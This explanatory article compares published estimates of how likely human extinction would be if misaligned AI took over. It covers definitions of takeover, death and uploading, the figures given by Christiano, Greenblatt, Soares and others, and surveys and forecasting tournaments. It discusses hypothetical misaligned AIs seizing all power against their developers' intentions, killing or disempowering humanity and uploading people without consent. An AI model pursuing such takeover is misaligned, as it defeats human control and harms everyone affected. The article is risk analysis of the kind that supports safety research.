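# How likely human extinction would be if misaligned AI took over

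## Takeover, extinction and the outcomes between them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over Earth's civilisation. People who study the risk worry mainly about takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. They disagree about what would happen to humans afterwards. The AIs might kill everyone, kill most people, or kill hardly anyone and run the world without regard to what humans want.

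The chance that AIs take over is different from the chance that a takeover would end in human extinction. Whether AIs take over depends on how hard it is to give them the intended aims, how fast their abilities grow, and how careful companies and governments are. Whether everyone would then die depends on what the AIs would do with eight billion people who could no longer stop them. Someone can consistently think that a takeover is very unlikely and that it would kill everyone if it happened.

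A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. The chance of extinction by way of takeover is then a product:

P(takeover and extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

Suppose, for illustration, that one person puts the chance of AI takeover at 20% and the chance of extinction given takeover at 25%. That implies a 5% chance of extinction through takeover and a 15% chance of a takeover that some people survive. A second person, whose estimates are 10% and 50%, also arrives at a 5% chance of extinction. Both would give the same answer to a survey question about extinction through AI takeover, even though they disagree about how likely takeover is and how likely it is to cause extinction.

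Much of the debate over how likely extinction would be after a takeover has taken place among a fairly small group of people who respond to one another on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed. Paul Christiano was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him, and had earlier run OpenAI's language-model alignment team. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris work at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they turn out to be misaligned. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superhuman AI. All five regard takeover as a serious danger, even though they disagree about extinction.

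### The vocabulary

Extinction means that no human being remains alive. Writers who say "literal extinction" usually want to rule out near-extinction, in which over 99% of people die but some survive. The difference can be large, since 1% of eight billion is eighty million people, about the population of Germany.

Disempowerment means that humans live on but have permanently lost control of their collective future. Preservation means that the AI deliberately keeps some or all humans in existence, in whatever form. The two often go together, since an AI normally rules the people it preserves. But humans could also survive for a time without being deliberately preserved, because the AIs had not yet started using the land they live on.

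Expected fatalities are the average share of people killed, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If there is a 30% chance that everyone dies, a 20% chance that half do and a 50% chance that nobody does, expected fatalities are 40% (30% + 10% + 0%). They are also 40% if it is certain that exactly 40% of people die, but then there is no chance of extinction. An estimate of either expected fatalities or the probability of extinction therefore doesn't determine the other.

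Industrial expansion is the rapid growth of AI-run industry on Earth and in space after a takeover, which could make Earth unlivable. A slight motivation is a reason to keep humans alive for which an AI would use only a tiny share of its resources, such as a billionth. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman ability, and it may be fast or slow. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. An upload is a digital copy of a person's brain that could run as a mind. Nobody can make one today, but uploads matter to the definitions because an AI that wanted to preserve people might keep them as uploads.

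### Dying and having a bad future

Christiano distinguishes extinction risk, the risk of dying, from existential risk, the risk of a bad future. People tend to conflate the two when they ask him about the risk from AI. He thinks there is a good chance of a bad future without extinction, such as one in which AI systems take over but do not kill everyone.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves sorts definitions of the term into four broad approaches. One defines existential catastrophe as human extinction. Greaves considers this a useful concept, but it leaves out outcomes that would be similarly bad, which the other three approaches try to include. Permanent disempowerment is an obvious candidate. If the definition is wide enough to include it, a takeover that eight billion people survive could still be an existential catastrophe. Someone could then think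 that a takeover would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe but would probably not cause extinction.

Greenblatt thinks a takeover would destroy most of the potential value of the long-run future whether or not people survive it, and he mainly cares about that loss. Soares has welcomed this common ground. He thinks a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humanity in something like the position of zoo animals. They disagree about what would happen to living people but largely agree that the future would be lost. Greenblatt doubts that moderate differences over fatalities should change what anyone does. He raised the matter anyway because he thinks it is bad to base a warning on weak arguments and expects intelligent readers to notice them.

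A reader asked Christiano whether "dying" meant literally everyone, and whether it included an AI leaving so few people alive that the species ended when they died naturally. He answered that his probability was for "most" humans dying, by which he meant more than half. It covered the ten years after the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The probability is not an estimate of extinction, since it includes many scenarios in which billions of people survive.

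### What Greenblatt's definitions include

Greenblatt gives the most exact definitions in this debate, mostly in the footnotes to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power held by civilisations originating on Earth. The AIs must be going egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans may be controlling them. A general using obedient AIs to seize a country, or the whole world, would therefore not count as takeover.

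He also does not count it as a takeover if the AIs acquire their power through payment or trade with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. The same applies if digital post-humans, such as emulated human minds, hold an appreciable fraction of the power.

These exclusions affect the conditional probability even when people expect the same futures. The earlier invented figures were 20% for takeover and 25% for extinction given takeover. Suppose there is also a separate 5% chance that AIs buy their way to total power, honour the bargain and leave humanity alive. Greenblatt would not count that 5% as takeover. Someone who did would report a 25% chance of takeover and a 20% chance of extinction given takeover. Both would put the chance of takeover followed by extinction at 5%.

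His definition of death is broader than the medical one. It includes any modification made without a person's informed consent that the person would consider about as bad as death or worse, or that turns them into an extremely different person. Uploading counts as death only if the person did not consent to it and would not be fine with it on reflection. Their objection can be entirely to what happens to the upload afterwards.

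Literal extinction then means that every human in the universe is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover, and that the takeover caused it. Greenblatt does not count it as extinction if humans make an informed decision to cease existing or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. He sets aside the possibility that the AIs later simulate human-like beings with no real causal descent from people now living. He also allows for fates other than death that are as bad or worse, which an estimate of extinction risk does not include.

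This technical sense of "extinction" is both broader and narrower than the ordinary one. Humanity could count as extinct even if the planet were still full of living human bodies. It might also count as surviving with no biological humans left, provided that people had willingly moved their minds into machines.

Even with definitions this careful, readers can lose track of what a number is conditional on. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* had to go back through the post to check whether its closing figures assumed a takeover, and asked Greenblatt to add the words "conditional on AI takeover", which he did.

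### Six hard cases

Some outcomes are hard to classify under any definition. In the table below, extinction in the plain sense means that no human is left alive. Greenblatt's sense is the one just described. The last column uses Christiano's threshold, more than half of humanity dead within ten years of powerful AI, and assumes that the takeover and its consequences fall within those ten years. Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano has classified these outcomes himself, so the verdicts come from applying their wording.

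| Outcome | Extinction in the plain sense? | Extinction for Greenblatt? | "Most humans die" for Christiano? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs upload everyone without consent and destroy the bodies | Yes, unless an upload is a living human being | Only if nobody would accept it on reflection | Open: his wording does not settle whether an upload has died |
| AIs scan everyone's brain, destroy the bodies and never run the scans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
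| A small population lives on in shelters or a zoo; the rest die | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone lives out a natural lifespan but has no descendants | Yes, after about a century | Yes, unless people made an informed choice to cease | No |
| AIs kill 99% of people and the remnant dies out later | Yes, once the last person dies | Yes, if within 300 years and because of the takeover | Yes |
| AIs rewire every mind to approve of them | No | Yes | Open: nobody's body dies |

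All six are bad futures in Christiano's sense, since in each of them AIs have taken control of what becomes of humanity.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that an AI could keep humans as uploads, or stored brain scans, without running them. It could leave them paused until it met another civilisation that valued biological minds, which the commenter thought so unlikely that the people would be as good as dead. Greenblatt agreed that uploads paused for ever count as death. He added that he would expect the AI to run a few of them if it had any motive at all, because this would take very few resources on a cosmic scale.

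It is difficult to classify a person whose scan is stored for more than 300 years and then run, and Greenblatt's footnotes don't cover revival. Soares has asked similar questions about cases where the AI sells several copies of you, where you are first run billions of years from now in an alien zoo, or where the aliens distort your mind before restoring it. He thinks the traditional concept of death becomes unreliable in such cases, and he regards the whole topic as a tangent.

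The outcome in which an AI keeps a few people alive in zoo-like conditions is less exotic, and it probably does more to confuse comparisons between authors. Greenblatt says that an extremely small motivation to keep humans alive might not stop an AI from boiling the oceans and destroying the biosphere while it kept some people in a shelter. That would not be extinction, however few people survived. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* puts outright extinction in the same category as a tiny fraction of humanity surviving in zoo-like conditions, so its estimate for that category can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's estimate for extinction without guessing how much of it comes from cases with survivors.

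If people now living left no descendants, humanity would go extinct even if the AIs killed no one. Extinction could therefore be certain while expected fatalities among people now living were close to zero. The usual worry is the reverse, that a high death toll will be mistaken for extinction. One commenter under Greenblatt's post made a similar distinction between two kinds of doom. In one, everyone dies suddenly and prematurely within a century. In the other, vastly fewer humans are born and thrive over the next five hundred years or more than otherwise would have. The first would cause the second, but the second can happen without the first, and the commenter thought the second much more likely.

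Greenblatt's exemption for informed choice can be hard to apply. AIs might neither sterilise nor threaten anyone, but supply companionship so agreeable that people stop having children. Whether this counts as extinction depends on whether people understood what was happening and chose it, which observers could dispute even if they agreed on every birth and death.

Under the 300-year limit, it counts as extinction if the remnant dies out 290 years after the takeover, but not if it dies out after 310. Any fixed limit has this defect, but without one, extinction in the very distant future would count as long as somebody could trace it back to the takeover. The requirement that the takeover cause the extinction is harder to apply than the time limit. Eighty million people do not ordinarily die out, so something would have to keep killing them or preventing births, such as a ruined climate or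 the steady loss of habitable land to industry. Greenblatt's definition covers those cases if the takeover caused them.

Greenblatt's definition of literal extinction counts people as dead if an AI has changed them into somebody else without their consent, even if they are still biologically alive. He calls this outcome unlikely. He includes it because AIs might end up with strong preferences about the state of existing humans, and he does not want a world in which an AI had altered everyone beyond recognition to count as one in which everyone survived.

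### Whether uploading is death

The longest argument over definitions concerns uploading. Soares and Greenblatt had part of it in the comments under Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a LessWrong post defending the title of the MIRI book. Soares said he was comfortable with "everyone dies" despite some chance of survival because he found the survival scenarios less likely than Greenblatt did and was willing to classify more things as death.

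His examples were an AI that makes creatures that are to humans what dogs are to wolves, an AI that makes another strange optimised thing with a distorted relationship to humanity, and an AI that sells digitised backups of humanity to aliens. A book title has no room for caveats, and he expected one about backups and aliens to confuse and frustrate general readers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious, pre-tested messages and might act if someone made the case plainly.

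Greenblatt replied that this difference did not matter much. He was willing to count non-consensual uploading as death, along with any modification that people would find horrifying on reflection, but he still expected some humans to be alive in the normal sense in the majority of takeovers. He guessed that once the AIs had secured their power, keeping physical humans alive would take somewhere between no more resources than making uploads and a thousand times more. Either amount would be a tiny fraction of the resources of many galaxies. An AI willing to spend resources on uploads would therefore usually be willing to keep physical humans alive too, so counting uploads as deaths would change the probabilities little.

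A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that the factor was only a thousand. The commenter thought that keeping people alive for generations would take vastly more resources than storing them without running them and switching them on if a buyer appeared. Greenblatt answered that, for a patient AI, delay matters most. To spare people physically, the AI must pause its industrial expansion long enough to build shelters and move people into them. To upload them, it must round them up and scan them before they die. He argued that the two delays are comparable, and that giving humans an entire star later would be negligible compared with either. The commenter was largely persuaded about delay. The discussion of slight concern for humans considers how well the argument about resources holds up.

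The commenter also asked readers to suppose that the AI has manoeuvred people into a position where they can die, live at some modest standard, or become uploads with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most people, on reflection, would choose uploading. The commenter thought this was ambiguous consent at best, and that most people, given their current beliefs, would consider it closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt conceded that uploads which people accept only afterwards are hard to classify, especially if the AI uploads them because it has correctly predicted that they will accept. He leaned towards not calling this death, and repeated that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would not change his numbers much.

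Another participant doubted that the forum's intuitions were typical, noting that many LessWrong readers are more or less transhumanist, whereas a good part of the population would find these alternatives more frightening than death. A religious person who expects the soul to continue might prefer dying to becoming an upload that an AI trades to aliens. If that is right, the same procedure could count as death for one person but not for another under Greenblatt's test, and the number of deaths in a world of uploads would depend on what people would think of it after reflection. Nobody has measured that, though the poll would have been a crude start.

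Greenblatt thought the status of non-consensual uploads mattered very little to the estimate. He expects the effort to keep humans alive to come largely from a wish to respect their preferences, and a being with that wish would not upload people who regard uploading as death unless it had no better option. When the commenter kept returning to the point, Greenblatt remarked with some surprise that it seemed to be a real crux for the commenter.

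The commenter replied that either ruling on uploads would be acceptable, but saw a more basic problem. A slightly kind AI, or aliens willing to trade with an AI to keep humans, could want so many different things from us that it seemed very unlikely they would want exactly what living humans want for themselves. On that view, a large share of the worlds in which humanity is "preserved" contain something other than people going on with their lives, and the estimate depends heavily on whether those worlds count as survival or death.

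Greenblatt later partly conceded that the definition of extinction matters. Elsewhere under the same post, he wrote that on reflection he had become a little less optimistic, and he put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%. He said that the details of what counts as extinction "might matter a bunch" and that uncertainty about them was driving much of the change in his views. He could still hold that uploads alone change little, because a tiny remnant in a shelter or a population altered past recognition also makes it hard to say what counts as extinction. But his earlier and later figures are not for quite the same event.

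## The published estimates

Only a handful of people have published a probability of human extinction given an AI takeover, most of them in blog posts or replies to blog posts. Their estimates range from 20% or less to near certainty. The table lists them roughly by date. "Stated" means the person gave a probability conditional on takeover or something close to it. "Derived" means the conditional probability is calculated from other things the person said.

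Greenblatt gave his 2023 estimate in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a LessWrong post on why an AI indifferent to humans would kill them. Christiano's percentages come from a post of the same year in which he answered several versions of the question of how likely a really bad outcome is. One row gives the estimate of someone who replied to Christiano there, and another gives that of a reader of Greenblatt's 2025 notes on the Redwood Research site. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, gave his figure in a 2026 forum discussion.

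| Who | Date | Event, given takeover | Number | How the number arises | Stated or derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | Over half of humanity dead within ten years of powerful AI | About 50% | 11% ÷ 22% | Derived |
| Commenter replying to Christiano | 2023 | Everyone dead | At most about 50% | "Many" people live reasonable lives in about half of takeovers | Derived |
| Greenblatt | 2023 | Over 99% killed | 50% | Judgement | Stated |
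| Greenblatt | 2023 | Everyone killed | About 33% | Two thirds of the 50% | Derived from two stated figures |
| Greenblatt, later edit | After 2023 comment | Over half killed; over 99% killed | 40%; 20% | Judgement | Stated |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Literal extinction within 300 years | About 25% (expected fatalities about 50%) | Sum over several causes of death | Stated |
| Greenblatt, in the comments | After 2025 notes | Something "effectively like extinction" | Maybe 25% | Revision after debate | Stated, but its scope is unclear |
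| Reader of Greenblatt's notes | After 2025 notes | Everyone dead | Roughly 85–90% or more | At most 10–15% that AIs care even a little | Derived |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Everyone dead | Near certainty | Argument, with no figure | Derived: their condition is that someone builds superhuman AI |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | As in Greenblatt's 2025 notes | About 25% | "Mostly" agrees with Greenblatt | Stated by reference |
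| MacAskill | 2026 | Extinction before 2100, given disempowerment | Under 50%, maybe 20% or less | 100% minus his chance of survival | Stated as a chance of survival |
| Levin | 2026 | Extinction or a tiny captive remnant | About 78% | 29% ÷ 37% | Derived |

Several of these numbers are easy to misread as the probability of extinction given takeover.

### Christiano's 50%

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. This included a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, and a 7% chance that those systems don't take over but build smarter AI that later does. He put the chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover at 11%, half his estimate for takeover itself.

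Christiano uses "most" to mean only more than half, so this is not a 50% chance of extinction. He did not say how much of the 11% he would assign to everyone dying. His figures therefore imply that the chance of a takeover killing everyone within his ten-year window is at most about 50%, and it could be a good deal lower.

The two figures may also cover different periods. The 11% covers only deaths within the ten years, but the 22% appeared to have no such limit, because "further down the line" might mean decades. If the whole 7% lay beyond the ten years, the 11% would have to be divided by the remaining 15%, giving a ratio of about 73%. When a reader asked Christiano what he had meant, he replied that almost all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years, and that his views were not precise enough to draw the distinction. That brings the ratio back to about 50%.

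It also fits his comment under Soares's post that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". That comment is about a slightly different event, since two billion deaths would count as "billions" without being most of humanity.

Christiano's post gives a 9% chance that most humans die for reasons other than takeover, such as a more destructive war. In a later sum, he labelled the same 9% "additional extinction probability". When a reader queried the wording, he said he had been imprecise. He had assumed that the chance of most humans dying in this way was very similar to the chance of extinction. He thought this was close to true but was not sure. Applying the same assumption to takeovers would put the chance of extinction given takeover near 50%, but Christiano did not do this.

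He told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. Only the 15% estimate related to his day job, and he advised against deferring to any of the numbers.

The commenter who replied to him reached similar figures by a different method. The commenter thought there was a 60% chance that people would solve alignment (the problem of giving AI the intended aims) before AIs could take over, given that one of the two happens. The commenter also allowed a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misuse and a 33% chance that events would fit none of these categories. This came to a 24% chance of takeover and a 31% chance of doom. The commenter expected many humans to live pretty reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, and so put the chance that everyone dies at "more like 15–20% than 30%".

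Halving 24% gives 12% for extinction through takeover, and adding the roughly 7% for misuse gives 19%, which agrees with the commenter's range. But this sum counts every takeover that doesn't leave many people living reasonable lives as extinction. Some of those takeovers would presumably leave a few survivors, or many survivors living badly. Half is therefore again an upper limit on the chance of extinction given takeover, and it covers only the futures that fit the commenter's categories.

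### Greenblatt's changing figures

Greenblatt is the only person in the table who has published several estimates of roughly the same thing. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill over 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Multiplying the two gives a 33% chance of extinction. He did not count it as killing if the AI froze everyone's brain and revived them later, or let people live out a normal lifespan and then ended human civilisation.

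When a commenter asked why his estimate was as high as 50%, given that so many of his arguments pointed the other way, he replied that after more thought he felt closer to a third that day. With the same two-thirds multiplier, this implies about a 22% chance of extinction. He later edited the original comment to say that mass death and extinction now seemed notably less likely to him, with perhaps a 40% chance that over half of people would be killed and a 20% chance that over 99% would be. The chance of extinction is then at most 20%, and about 13% if he still thought that killing over 99% of people would mean extinction in two thirds of cases.

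Greenblatt's 2025 figure of 25% for extinction is higher than the edited comment implies. Part of the difference may come from the Redwood Research notes' broad definition of death and 300-year limit, both of which tend to raise the figure. In a footnote, Greenblatt says he began the notes to explain why he thought extinction and deaths were much more likely than someone else did. The notes later became part of the argument over the MIRI book, in which his estimate is among the lower ones.

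He revised his estimates again during the debate that followed. In the notes, he had put the chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people at around 25%, and the chance that it causes extinction at 15%. In the comments, he raised the chance that rapid industrial expansion kills over half of people to maybe 35%, and gave maybe 25% for something effectively like extinction. It is unclear whether that 25% covers extinction from industrial expansion alone or from all causes. If it covers industrial expansion alone, it had risen from 15%, and his overall figure would now be about a third, assuming his estimates for other causes stayed the same. If it covers all causes, his overall figure had not changed.

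In 2026, Shlegeris was asked for the chance of human extinction in the next ten years. He answered that AI takeover in that period was about 35% likely and that, conditional on takeover, he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's notes. Multiplying 35% by Greenblatt's 25% gives about a 9% chance that a takeover in the next ten years leads to extinction within the following 300 years. Greenblatt said in the same discussion that he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years, while full extinction might take considerably longer. On these views, the chance of extinction within ten years would be lower than 9%, but neither of them said by how much.

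MacAskill's estimate covers a shorter period than Greenblatt's. He wrote that, conditional on human disempowerment, he was over 50% confident, and maybe 80% or more, that the human species would continue until after 2100. This leaves maybe 20% or less for extinction this century. His condition is also broader. He thinks that humans in general feel fairly fine about disempowerment in most scenarios where it happens, which suggests that he includes gradual, peaceful losses of control that Greenblatt might not call takeover. That alone would make his number smaller than Greenblatt's.

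These low estimates come from people who read one another. Shlegeris adopted Greenblatt's figures, and MacAskill called Greenblatt's notes probably the best thing written on expected fatalities. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three had investigated separately. Greenblatt described the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and regretted that LessWrong's moderators had featured them instead of something better.

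### The high estimates

Yudkowsky and Soares attach no percentage to the title of their book, and the title has a different condition from the other estimates. It says what happens if anyone builds superhuman AI, where the others say what happens if AI takes over. The two are connected by a product. If extinction comes only through takeover:

P(extinction given building) = P(takeover given building) × P(extinction given takeover)

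Neither factor on the right can exceed 100%, so each must be at least as large as the product. Someone who gives a 95% probability of extinction if superhuman AI is built must therefore give at least a 95% probability of extinction if AI takes over. A moderate estimate of the first probability would imply very little about the second.

When pressed under his 2023 post, Soares was more guarded. He said he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity having a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo. He thought humanity was unlikely to survive in its own solar system with primitive technology, and he saw no other plausible way for it to continue without going through something he would squarely call death.

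One participant in that discussion objected that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences, with near certainty, that everyone would be killed. The participant said that most people care far more about whether they and their families die than about who controls distant galaxies, so the claim, if false, would mislead them on what matters most to them. Soares denied that his way of talking was misleading. He thought people could warn each other of lethal dangers without a caveat for every exotic afterlife, as religious people already do.

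A reader on the Redwood Research site shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but reached very different probabilities. The reader put the chance that AIs would care "even a little bit" about keeping humans alive at no more than 10 to 15%, whether because they cared themselves or because others would reward them for sparing us. Greenblatt accepts that AIs with effectively all power and no such motive would kill everyone. Together, these positions imply extinction in at least 85 to 90% of takeovers, or a little less if some AIs never undertake a large industrial expansion, though the reader did not state this figure.

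Levin put 29% on a category that merges extinction with the survival of a tiny captive remnant, 8% on superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% on its killing under 1%. The 29% isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25%, because Levin's figures appear to include futures without a takeover. The three add up to 100%, and he said that "conditional on takeover" they came out at around 89% expected fatalities.

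That last remark shows that the first three figures are not conditional on takeover. Suppose that everyone dies in the 29% case and that half of humanity dies on average in the 8% band. Expected deaths are then 29% + 4% = 33% of humanity. If the figures were conditional on takeover, expected fatalities given takeover would be 33%, far below 89%. If takeover instead covers both the 29% and the 8% outcomes, its probability is 37%, and expected fatalities given takeover are 33 ÷ 37, or 89%, as Levin reported. By the same arithmetic, the probability of extinction or a tiny captive remnant given takeover is 29 ÷ 37, or about 78%.

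The 78% includes cases with survivors, so the figure for strict extinction must be somewhat lower. The division also assumes that every takeover kills at least 1% of people. A takeover that killed fewer would fall inside Levin's 63%, along with the futures with no takeover. If such takeovers made up 10 points of that 63%, the chance of takeover would be 47% and the conditional figure would fall to 62%. Levin did not say what share of the 63% they make up. He described his estimate as arithmetically closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's but geometrically closer to Greenblatt's. He expects about 11% of people to survive a takeover, while Greenblatt expects 50% and Yudkowsky and Soares expect practically none.

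### Probabilities of extinction without a condition

Most of the numbers that newspapers report are unconditional probabilities of extinction or "doom" by some date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who thinks it more than 10% likely that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Unlike many such estimates, this one is clearly about extinction, but calculating the probability of extinction given takeover also requires Hubinger's probability of takeover. If he thought takeover was 35% likely in that time, as Shlegeris does, the probability of extinction given takeover would be at least 29%, and if he thought it was 12% likely, at least 83%. Both calculations assume that he expects AI to kill everyone only through takeover.

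In the same column, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, calls a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. P(doom), short for the probability of doom, has no agreed meaning, which causes trouble when others repeat the figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But the Axios article it links to is about Amodei's P(doom), which may well cover more than extinction.

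A few people break their P(doom) into steps, one of which can be the conditional probability. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on AI risk, lists eleven claims, which he calls the Doom Train. Anybody who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. The tenth is that unaligned superintelligence will spare us. The August 2026 blog post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* goes through the list and says that this claim never seemed plausible, which suggests a high conditional probability of doom.

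The headline figure of 17.42% gives no further information about how likely extinction would be after a takeover. It is a weighted average of the blogger's own 42.22% chance of doom, calculated from all eleven claims, and other people's forecast of a 0.88% chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, which gets 60% of the weight. The average combines two different events, since the blogger allows that doom may include a stable dictatorship in which nobody dies. Averaging also lowers the probability of the whole chain of claims at once, so there is no way to tell how much of the reduction belongs to the step about humans being spared.

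### Surveys of researchers

The main surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists did not ask how likely human extinction would be if AI took over.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), the median answer was a 20% chance that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. A world of contented people under permanent AI rule could count as such a loss, so the answers don't show how many people respondents expected to die.

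AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much broader population, namely people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its autumn 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The main question on the worst outcomes asked for one probability covering both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent who expects AIs to rule over billions of living humans could give the same answer as one who expects them to kill everybody. An earlier round, in 2022, had 738 responses, a 17% response rate, but a reader who checked the data found that only 162 people had answered one of the questions on extinction. Of these, 62 gave a probability of at least 20%.

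A much smaller and more committed sample comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. In February 2026 attendees were asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 agreed to publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or above.

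The question merged the two outcomes and did not mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction "fairly hard" and attributed most of the probability to events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. That person's estimate includes extinctions without a takeover, so it overstates the chance of extinction through takeover by an unknown amount.

Other respondents split the total differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. If that person's combined figure was the median of 25%, extinction would make up less than 40% of it. Another thought that if progress takes power away from humans, extinction is quite likely too, because ceding control will probably not go well. A third did not count it as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences kept a major influence on the future, even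 with no present-day humans left. If the organisers had asked about extinction and disempowerment separately, these three might have given very different conditional probabilities.

Critics of the survey were more worried about who had answered it. One attendee of the forum discussion thought the organisers had selected heavily for people who already shared a certain cluster of views, and guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another said the sample might underweight some groups, including MIRI, academic machine learning and people campaigning for a pause in AI development. MIRI's members give some of the highest estimates of extinction given takeover, so leaving them out would lower any conditional figure drawn from the survey.

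### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to the question by separating extinction from smaller catastrophes. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament it ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts in fields related to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and the chance of extinction from AI by then at 0.0001%. The ratio suggests that about one in a hundred AI catastrophes would cause extinction.

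That 1% is conditional on a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, rather than on an AI takeover. A terrorist could cause such a catastrophe by using AI to design a disease, without any AI seizing power. And a takeover could happen without a tenth of humanity dying. Eight years is also a short time for the slower routes to extinction.

Dividing a group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe can also introduce a purely statistical error. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 2%, 4% and 10%, and of extinction at 0.2%, 4% and 1%, respectively. The medians are 4% and 1%, so the ratio is 25%. But the forecasters' individual probabilities of extinction given catastrophe are 10%, 100% and 10%, with a median of 10%. Researchers can avoid this error by calculating each forecaster's conditional probability before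 taking the median, or by asking forecasters for it directly.

The tournament's forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 varied widely. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% ran from under one in a million to 37%. The institute later brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI, to see whether discussion would explain the gap. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12%, a ratio of more than 150 to 1. The estimates in the table, from people who all take takeover seriously, differ by a factor of about five at most. The sceptics in these studies probably mostly doubted that AIs would take over, but an unconditional figure for existential catastrophe doesn't show what they thought would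 happen if AIs did.

More recent rounds have asked about large numbers of deaths. The institute surveyed its expert panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. They thought a catastrophe far less likely. The institute gives the experts' chance of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives the median superforecaster's chance as 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. If the questions are comparable, the superforecasters' figure for 2030 has risen tenfold since 2022, even though much less time remains for a catastrophe to happen.

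The blogger nevertheless doubts that superforecasters have caught up, since they gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This suggests that they underestimate how fast AI improves, and so perhaps the chance of takeover. It has much less bearing on whether an AI that had taken over would spare anyone.

The institute has also begun to publish forecasts by AI models on a public dashboard. Harford reports that their forecasts for the chance of AI killing about a billion people are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and that their forecast for a catastrophe from any cause is 8.5% by 2050. He sees an advantage in including smaller events, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, because people can observe them and learn from them. Extinction after an AI takeover has no comparable smaller version. If an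 AI gained power over one company and was then stopped, that would reveal little about how it would treat humans once it had no reason to fear them.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (reissued in 2026), criticizes all such estimates. It argues that, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, they come from no validated model or method, and that putting a number on a guess makes it look like more than a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. Their criticism is fair for the table above, because none of its estimates comes from a tested method. Even Greenblatt's, the most elaborate, comes from multiplying and adding his own judgements. The numbers are still useful for showing where people disagree. Greenblatt's 25% and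 the Redwood reader's implied 85% or more can't both be right, and because both explain their reasoning, we can see that they disagree about how likely an AI is to have some reason to spare us.

### The forum polls on doom

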